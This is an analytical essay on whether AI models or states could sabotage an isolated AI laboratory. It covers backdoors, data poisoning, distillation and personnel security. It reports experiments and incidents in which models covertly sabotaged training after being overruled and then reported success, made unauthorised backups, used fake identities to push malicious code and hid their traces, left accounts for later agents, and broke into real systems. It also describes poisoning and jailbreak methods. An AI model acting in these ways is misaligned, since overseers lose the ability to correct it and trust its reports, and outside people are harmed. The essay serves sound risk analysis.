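IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two of the three companies the committees examined use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thinks replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common the models are.

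The third company was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. An AI laboratory could therefore acquire a Chinese model, or code written by one, as part of an American product. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want suppliers to list the AI components in their products. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

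The committees acknowledged that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University, told KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, that this "simply cannot happen" when a company uses its own infrastructure. An air gap makes such a leak even less likely, but it does not prevent the model from giving bad code or advice.

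Specialists disagree about how likely it is that a downloaded model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An April 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks called backdoors in open-weight models extremely hard to detect and said the problem was not just theoretical. It cited a security company's count of more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading them. A suspicious file may contain only ordinary unsafe code, and is not evidence of a backdoor in a model's weights. Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, told KrASIA that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented case.

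According to Just Security, an online policy journal, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested several Chinese open-weight models, published five reports on them since January 2025, and found significant security vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities do not prove deliberate tampering, since carelessly trained models have them too.

An isolated laboratory has one advantage with a downloaded model. The weights stay the same unless the laboratory changes them, and the maker never sees what staff ask. Fast16's developers appear to have followed their victims' software updates for years. The maker of an open-weight model would instead have to decide in advance what to hide in it. The laboratory can test its copy for as long as it likes, but a test that doesn't include a backdoor's trigger will miss the backdoor.

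### Text from the web

Outside models also influence the web text that a laboratory trains on, because people now post a lot of AI-written material. Anyone can post text meant to influence future models without knowing anyone at the companies that will use it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that the danger of data poisoning depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Under that assumption, larger models would be safer because an attacker would need to supply an impractically large amount of text. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents,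 intended to make a model write normally until it met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one word fragment in 620,000. Souly and colleagues measured how unpredictable a model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text, and every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed an increase of more than 200.

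Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study does not show that 250 web pages could ruin a competitor's research. Producing gibberish on cue is much simpler than, for example, making subtle mistakes in one kind of experiment, and Souly and colleagues did not know whether complex behaviour would need more examples. Their largest model was also small by current standards. An outsider has no way to enter a trigger phrase on an air-gapped machine, so a fault that depends on one might never do anything there. Banerjee and Aarne expect that ordinary performance tests would fairly easily detect a model that performed badly all the time.

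Later training may also remove a planted fault, but a laboratory should not count on its usual training to do so. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that a similar fault slowly faded as they continued training on clean data, but they did not test a realistic version of the later training that companies use. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful planted behaviour could survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, more often in the larger ones. Results from such small models may not apply to the largest ones.

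An outsider has reportedly poisoned a widely used model. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. If the account is right, poisoned text got through a major developer's data collection and changed a finished model, though it is not known to have set back DeepSeek's research.

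Banerjee and Aarne call such attempts "spray and pray" because an outsider cannot control whether a company collects the text, whether it filters the text out, or whether training on it has the intended effect on the model. An air gap adds to this uncertainty because the attacker may never find out what happened. The laboratory could also screen its copy of the data for as long as its schedule allowed before moving it inside.

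### Data from another company's model

A developer can also train a model directly on the answers of a stronger one, a common technique called distillation. The September 2026 advisory accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale without permission. The agencies said that since at least late 2024, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development work and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

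China's commerce ministry called the US distillation accusations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation, and it accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the dispute came shortly before planned talks between the two countries.

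Both sides agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They mainly disagree about whether these companies broke the rules and how much they depended on distillation. The advisory gives long lists of models, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek was using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August of that year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This casts doubt on the details more than on the overall accusation, which names several companies and covers nearly two years.

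If the agencies are right, six AI developers went to great trouble to import output from American rivals' models, in far larger amounts than any engineer could bring in from a chatbot. They did so to catch up, and it seems to have worked, because the agencies say distillation gave them much shorter development times and lower costs. But it also gave the American companies some influence over what the six developers' models learned.

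The agencies advised American companies to use that influence. One of their three immediate recommendations was to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that training on the answers would bring less benefit. This is a defense against customers who break the terms of use, but to researchers at the receiving company it would look much like a poisoning attack, because their model would learn less than it should have for no obvious reason. The advisory says the Chinese companies already have systems for detecting such countermeasures. An engineer who asks a few questions from home would be unlikely to look like a distiller, but a laboratory that bought generated data in bulk through an intermediary might receive altered answers without knowing it.

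In that situation, people at the American company would have decided to alter the answers. No public case shows a deployed model choosing by itself to spoil a rival's code or data, though Anthropic has assessed whether its own models might do so.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading generated data and removing anything wrong or suspicious is not always a sufficient precaution. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it too began to name owls as its favourite animal.

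The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, and so started from the same weights, but not when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Giving the teacher a preference moves its weights in a certain direction from the shared starting point. Training the student to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, moves the student's weights partly in the same direction, so the student picks up some of the preference. If the student started from different weights, learning the same numbers would not be expected to move it towards a liking for owls.

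Dubiński and colleagues removed any mention of more complicated traits from the data, then tested whether those traits could still pass between models with the same base.

| Trait | Data the student learned from | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a phrase correctly | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if a request contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 23.5% | 0% if it contains a man's name |
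| Trying to cheat in a chess game it could not win fairly | Number sequences | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

Every student fell short of its teacher, which counted letters correctly 95.2% of the time and tried to cheat in every chess game. In the French and chess experiments, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next words. A company that collects a rival chatbot's answers usually gets only the text. The probabilities help, but the letter-counting experiment used text alone, so they are not always necessary.

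Later studies conflict on whether the two models must share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did. The typical increase among these was less than one point, though a few were much larger, up to 61 points.

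Tang and colleagues also found transfer between the Pythia and OLMo model families, but only in 14% of cases, and it was usually weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) tested for transfer between OLMo and Qwen and found none. Student models named the chosen animal about as often as before, or less often. Number sequences evidently transmit a trait reliably between closely related models, but poorly or not at all between unrelated ones. Ordinary prose may transmit more, since Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text.

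The strongest of these results do not apply to a company that trains its own model from scratch and then trains it on a rival's answers, because the two models have different bases. They would apply to a laboratory that trained an open-weight model on data from another version of the same model. Both laboratories' models could also pick up the teacher's mistakes, because distillation trains a model to copy its teacher's answers, including any wrong ones that nobody has caught.

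## How likely is a model to sabotage an isolated rival?

Code, advice and data from outside models can reach an isolated laboratory through ordinary work, but deliberate sabotage requires several other conditions. The model, or whoever directs it, must have a motive. The model must know enough about the rival to recognise its staff and choose a target, and it must be in contact with the right people. One of them must do something harmful or carry something harmful inside. The damage must be large enough to matter, and the laboratory must fail to discover it in time.

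An attempt succeeds only if all six conditions hold. If each had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, about one attempt in 64 would succeed. An attacker can raise the odds by trying many employees, but each attempt gives the laboratory another chance to notice.

### Why a state might do it

States have the clearest motive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no major power could let a rival gain a decisive lead through AI. They expect a threatened state to sabotage the leading project, and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. They compare covert sabotage to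 Stuxnet, and their examples include insiders who tamper with a model's weights or training data.

Critics have mainly doubted that such threats would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states cannot reliably track their rivals' progress, so they might miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. An air gap would make that progress even harder to track. But neither criticism gives much reason to expect less sabotage, since a government that cannot see inside a rival's project may act early out of fear.

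Sabotage through a chatbot would also be useless as a deterrent, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. A state would use this method to gain time, as the United States apparently did at Natanz.

Stuxnet and fast16 show that states have sabotaged weapons research they feared. American agencies have also advised companies to degrade their answers to suspected Chinese distillers, a milder form of interference. But no public case shows a state sabotaging a rival's AI project, so the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues rests on an analogy with weapons research, which is a good one if governments come to see advanced AI as a comparable threat.

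### Whether a model has a motive of its own

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, is the most direct published assessment of whether a model might sabotage a rival on its own initiative. It examined eight ways Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a later catastrophe, including by sabotaging research at other AI developers with the resources to train frontier models. Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking such sabotage unlikely and rated the strength of each.

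| Reason | Anthropic's rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent propensity to sabotage | Moderate | No sign of coherent harmful aims, and no important change expected when Claude works for another developer |
| Monitoring | Moderate | The other developer would have a fairly good chance of noticing suspicious reasoning or clumsy actions |
| Limited use by rivals | Weak | The terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing frontier models, but privacy limits enforcement |

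The first reason matters most here. Anthropic pointed out that people had used earlier Claude models widely without seeing signs of a hidden agenda. Its researchers had also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and these models behaved inconsistently or readily confessed. But its evidence about rivals came from what it called "a few very lightweight assessments", in which models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders more favourably than they did other leading developers. Anthropic described this as anecdotal and said it fell short of a propensity to sabotage.

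Anthropic was less confident about what it calls context-dependent misalignment, meaning a harmful aim that appears only in a narrow set of situations. A user revealing that they work for a rival could be one such situation, and a general test might never include it.

Anthropic's assessment assumes that the rival uses Claude directly in its research. A model outside an air gap could do less, because it cannot edit the rival's code or run experiments inside. Anthropic also counted only sabotage that makes a catastrophe more likely, so merely wasting a competitor's computing time might not qualify. MiniMax's reported use of Claude Code shows that the terms of service may do little to restrain a rival.

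### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 put the overall risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's arguments still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents gave Anthropic good reason to be less certain.

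The new rating covers all the ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, so it does not mean that Claude has become more hostile to rivals. Most of the analysis concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from use outside the company unlikely compared with harm from use inside, but called such harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

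METR, which evaluates AI models, published an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

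Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR said Anthropic made no redactions and changed none of the conclusions. If METR is right that the models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken with each more capable model, even if the models' aims stay the same.

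### Models that sabotaged work they objected to

Models have sabotaged AI research in experiments, though not because it belonged to a rival. Lynch and colleagues made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the main research agent on a fictional safety project at Google DeepMind. The team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection through training. Gemini had objected that this would also take away the model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader overruled it and restricted where it could post.

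In the run the researchers describe most fully, Gemini replaced the data that defined the planned change with zeros. Training finished normally after three hours without making the change, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only after the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data. If nobody had asked, the team would have used the resulting model, believing the change had worked.

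Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one of its 20 runs, when it made an unauthorised backup. The other ten models did nothing covert in a total of 200 runs, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average rate of up to about 2%. Those models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but told the team.

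Lynch and colleagues refined this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results don't compare models fairly and are a poor guide to real work. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Gemini sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, so there is little sign that these mentions were linked to its behavior.

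Gemini objected to the work itself, and the experiment did not test hostility to a rival. Such an objection could still affect an isolated laboratory. If its engineers asked an outside model for help with work the model objected to, such as training a model for weapons design, it might quietly help them less well, even with no loyalty to its own developer and no wish to see the laboratory fail. A direct test for rivalry would give a model identical tasks, described sometimes as work for its own developer and sometimes as work for a competitor. Apart from Anthropic's lightweight checks, no one appears to have published such a test.

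### A model that deceived people to finish a task

In July 2026 a model tried to get a real person to accept malicious code, though it had not been instructed to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking exercises against simulated networks, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a public open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

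The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused real harm. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

The agent was acting to solve its exercise, not out of hostility toward the maintainer. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed by permitted means, but it also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and could not establish to what extent it understood that it was dealing with real people.

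Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and AISI's partly to poor operational security, and also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

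These cases weaken the argument that a model without hostile aims is safe. A model can harm an outsider who is in the way of its goal, so its instructions may matter more than any lasting attitude to rivals. An agent tasked with keeping its developer ahead of competitors might treat a rival project as an obstacle, though nobody has published a test of this. A chatbot that answers an engineer's questions is normally tasked with helping that engineer, so pursuing its task single-mindedly would not lead it to sabotage the engineer's work.

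### From a motive to lasting damage

A model with a motive would also need to know whom to target and how. The project the AISI agent chose was easy to study because open-source developers usually publish their code and discussions, whereas an isolated laboratory hides its code. Some employees may mention their employer online or to a chatbot, but even a model that recognised them would see only the part of the work they described. Stuxnet's makers had detailed intelligence about the plant and still had to revise their code.

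The model would also have to act consistently across many conversations. A chatbot may remember one user's earlier questions, but it normally can't see its conversations with that user's colleagues. Separate copies can cooperate if they have somewhere to leave messages. In the AISI tests, one agent used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to post an offer to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Those agents had open internet access, which a chatbot answering technical questions may not have.

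Contact is the easiest condition to meet if staff use the model at home. Persuading an employee to betray the laboratory is probably very hard, but an employee might well bring in flawed code or a bad idea without suspecting anything. In AISI's case, a member of the public also suspected the agent's code and opened it only in a secure environment made for it. AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an attempt from succeeding.

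One flawed import is unlikely to do lasting damage, because laboratories already expect mistakes. Anthropic wrote in its February assessment that it tries not to rely too heavily on any single experiment or line of research, and that it checks findings more thoroughly as it comes to depend on them. A saboteur with only a few chances would therefore have to find an important result that nobody was likely to check. A fault that wasted 1% of a year's computing would delay the laboratory by less than four days, and a three-week delay would require wasting about 6%. Three weeks might matter to a project close to automating its own research, but most projects would recover.

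Discovery depends heavily on how often the saboteur has to act. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is noticed is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Anthropic makes a similar argument about sabotage inside the company, because a single discovery would prompt a search for the rest. But it expects monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results than when it writes code. An outside model's advice often consists of such suggestions.

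The air gap also keeps the model's developer from seeing the failed experiment, even if it has records of the conversations. The laboratory can see the failure but may have no record of what its staff asked the model at home. Developers also don't always notice problems in their own records. Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company found the resulting break-ins only in a later review, after the incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and employees.

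Of the conditions a model would need to sabotage a rival on its own, motive is the least likely to be met. Current models have sabotaged work they objected to and deceived people to finish a task, but no published evidence shows one trying to hold back a rival. Knowledge is the next least likely, because the model would depend on whatever the staff told it. Successful sabotage of this kind is therefore very unlikely with present models, though nobody has the data to estimate a probability.

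Sabotage by a state that uses a model as one of its tools is more likely than sabotage by a model alone. A state that feared a rival's project would already have a motive, and could supplement the model with spies and stolen documents. Its hardest problem would be causing enough damage before anyone discovered the cause.

### Why not attack over a network?

A saboteur who can break into a rival's computers does not need help from its staff, and AI models broke into real systems more than once in 2026. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and other services in July, and Claude models got into outside systems in tests that Anthropic disclosed. The Claude models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its released models, so their break-ins do not show what the released versions would do.

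Attempts may also fail, as the most serious ones did in AISI's tests, and no agent in those tests tried to attack the institute's own systems. Even so, if a laboratory's machines are connected to the internet, even indirectly, a model is much more likely to sabotage it by network intrusion than by influencing staff. Public evidence suggests that most of the work at today's leading AI companies is done on such machines.

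An air gap removes this route, so the attacker has to rely on people and the things they carry. Isolation therefore reduces the total risk, but a larger share of the remaining risk comes from staff and suppliers.

Skill at network intrusion would still help an attacker prepare. Employees' home computers and contractors' and suppliers' systems are mostly connected to the internet, as were the computers where most of the attacks in ESET's survey began. A state could use a capable model to search these systems for information about the laboratory's staff and software. Similar information was among the hardest things to obtain for the attack on Natanz.

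## Which controls on staff would a laboratory need?

An air gap shifts much of the remaining risk onto staff and suppliers, so an isolated laboratory has to decide whom to trust, what each person may do alone and how to notice when something goes wrong. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) sort the usual measures into those that come before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, those that continue afterwards, such as monitoring, and the management and culture that support both. Martin used to head the British government's authority on personnel security, yet he and Mercer call the evidence on the causes of insider risk "flimsy" and say that many customary measures have little research behind them.

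### Vetting and continuing checks

Most technology companies check little more than criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies borrow from the US government's security clearance process, which also covers finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Lying to government investigators can be a crime, so applicants have a reason to be honest that a private employer cannot give them. A company could put staff in its most sensitive roles through the full process, or use only parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services.

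The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Vetting can expose debts, undisclosed ties and false identities. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. But Martin and Mercer point out that most known insiders became a threat only after joining. RAND adds that a state may train agents for technical careers long before it chooses an employer for them, so they look like excellent candidates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk from foreign agents.

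Some American agencies use polygraphs, or lie detectors. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two while spying for Moscow. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Academies considered an example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, assuming fairly optimistic accuracy. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. A more lenient test would fail about 40 people but miss eight of the spies. The Academies concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. With the more sensitive test, a laboratory with 500 staff would wrongly suspect about 80 of them.

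Checks can continue after hiring. Most US government positions are now subject to continuous vetting, meaning routine checks for new information that might change the decision to trust someone, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version in their draft SL5 standard, which assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custody of model weights (SenL-5).

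| Level | Obligations added at this level | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Same form; closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Giving notice of travel; accepting joint authorisation | Adds interviews with the employee and referees |
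| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Same interviews; the most intensive monitoring |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if monitoring raised a concern. Thiergart and colleagues modelled the disclosure form on the government's, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use. They doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5 and think companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

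*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national programme, suggests the nuclear industry as a precedent. American nuclear regulations already require background investigations and psychological assessments for people who enter the protected parts of a power plant unescorted. New rules for AI companies could take years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate much of their research.

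### Fewer people with access

A laboratory can reduce its risk by giving fewer people access, even if it does not know who is dangerous. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance a year of causing a serious breach. With 500 people, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. With 50 people, it is about 5%.

In practice, employees' risks of being compromised are not independent. An adversary who wants access will concentrate on the 50 people who still have it. If that raised each person's risk to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of them is compromised would return to about 22%. Insiders also recruit one another, as friends and relatives did in some of the espionage cases that Herbig counted.

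A shared cause is the most relevant exception. If everyone trusts the same faulty tool or wrong advice, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either everyone causes a breach or nobody does, the chance of a breach is 0.1% whether 50 or 500 people have access. Reducing access would not lower that chance, although fewer people would be involved if a breach happened.

RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access to the weights, but RAND thinks better software could make restrictions less harmful to productivity. Researchers would use the weights through a restricted interface that makes copying difficult. Nevo also wants these interfaces to stop any one person from modifying the weights, so that they help against sabotage as well as theft.

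The SL5 draft's access rules would make it hard to limit how many people hold top-level clearance. All equipment on the air-gapped network, including the places where staff use it, must be inside protected areas. Anyone without SenL-5 clearance, even someone at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort the whole time they are inside. If one escort could supervise five researchers, 500 researchers would need 100 escorts, all cleared at the level meant for custodians of the weights. The laboratory would have to clear far more people at that level than it wanted, or let far fewer researchers work at once.

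Tight limits on access to information can also help a saboteur, because fewer colleagues see each result and can notice if it looks wrong. A laboratory worried about sabotage may therefore want to let many people read experimental records but very few change them.

### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. One engineer might write a change to the training code, another approve it and a third start the run. Investigations need the same separation. Peter Williams, who stole hacking tools from his employer, also oversaw the inquiry into the leak.

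The two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. American nuclear forces use it and require each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. A security guard watching an engineer edit training code would not meet that condition. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people in protected areas at all times and two approvals for sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them from a SenL-5 custodian. The American government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

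These rules work against a lone insider who acts knowingly, such as the intern whom ByteDance accused of tampering with its code. They also catch many honest mistakes. If one reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes, two independent reviewers will miss about 1%. But if both consult the same chatbot and accept the same wrong answer, they may miss nearly 10% between them. The second signature adds little protection unless the second person checks the work differently.

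### Monitoring, and help for staff in trouble

At SL3, RAND requires an insider-threat programme, paired with a way for staff to report security risks. At SL4, it extends vetting to investors and others with influence over the company. Logs are good for detecting theft, because copying thousands of files is unusual. They are less useful against sabotage, because researchers routinely change code and run experiments. A deceived engineer's behaviour will also look normal, because the engineer believes the work is legitimate.

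Monitoring software has the same problem as the polygraph. When real saboteurs are very rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and investigators who treat each one as an accusation will soon lose the staff's cooperation. After an alarm, they should usually take a second look at the person's work before anyone questions the person.

Personal trouble may give earlier warning than computer logs. A 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University found that a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, had triggered most of the computer sabotage it examined. Fair handling of quarrels over credit and computing time, confidential counselling and help with debts are therefore security measures. A rule that staff who promptly report a small breach will not lose their jobs also helps, because it weakens a blackmailer's hold over them.

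Vetting can discourage staff from seeking help, since an employee has a reason to avoid a doctor if treatment for depression might count against their clearance. Counsellors should work separately from the security team, and staff should know exactly when counsellors would have to disclose what they are told.

A laboratory also needs ways to help employees who are being coerced. Nevo calls for clear procedures for AI company staff to contact government agencies when they receive threats or notice suspicious activity, and expects that key people may eventually need special protection. RAND's SL5 includes protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material. A laboratory should extend this help to employees' families, because states also threaten relatives.

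### What American reforms achieved

The US government tried many of these measures after Chelsea Manning's disclosures. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with access to classified networks to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. Minimum standards issued in November 2012 required agencies to monitor users and train employees. Edward Snowden was copying NSA files at about that time. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its latest monitoring software at the Hawaii site where he worked.

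The NSA then began another set of reforms, and in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of them. The agency had carried out four at least in part, including two-person access to data centres and an extra authentication step for system administrators. But it had not secured all its server racks or extended the extra step to every high-risk user. It had also not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems or the number authorised to move data on removable media, and had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users. The agency could not document how many privileged users it had started with.

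In the month the audit came out, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. Jack Teixeira's leaks followed in 2022 and 2023. These cases show that a rich agency with legal powers, experienced investigators and a recent disaster to learn from still struggled to limit access. A private laboratory should not expect to limit access quickly after an alarm. The cases do not prove that the reforms were useless, since nobody knows how many leaks the reforms prevented.

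Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, found similar failures elsewhere. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), they warned managers not to assume that background checks would solve the problem, that staff would follow security rules, or that colleagues would act on warning signs. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, for example, colleagues had noticed his growing extremism, but the army did not act on it. Bunn and Sagan also warned against relying on any single measure and against worrying only about malicious insiders.

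The guide's cases are failures chosen for their lessons, so they cannot show how often good security works. But the same problems recur in very different organisations, and Teixeira's supervisors repeated one of them nine years after the guide appeared.

### When the influence comes from an AI

Vetting and continuing checks look for signs of a human adversary, such as an unexplained payment, a foreign friend or a suspicious trip. An engineer who has absorbed a false idea from a chatbot shows none of these signs and could pass a perfect lie detector test, because the engineer believes the idea. Measures that test the work would still help, such as review by someone with an independent source of information.

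Published advice on suspicious contacts mainly covers contact with people. Gekker and colleagues recommend regular training to help staff recognise manipulation and report worrying contacts, and the SL5 draft makes reporting foreign contacts compulsory from SenL-3. Neither Nevo's proposal nor the SL5 draft's summary of employees' obligations covers what staff may ask an outside AI model, though the draft leaves the full terms of those obligations to a separate document.

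Some companies have rules on outside models. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks after engineers uploaded source code to ChatGPT. Samsung also asked employees who used such tools on their own devices not to enter anything about its business. These rules were meant to keep secrets from leaking. They would also make it harder for a model to identify whom it was advising, but would not stop an employee from believing a wrong answer.

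An isolated laboratory could add a few rules of its own:

- Give staff a good model inside the air gap, so that they have less reason to use one at home for work.
- Tell them not to reveal their employer or current project to an outside model.
- Have them note when a proposal or technical claim came from an outside model, so that a reviewer can check it elsewhere.
- Ask them to report any model that urges them to break a rule or keep something from colleagues.

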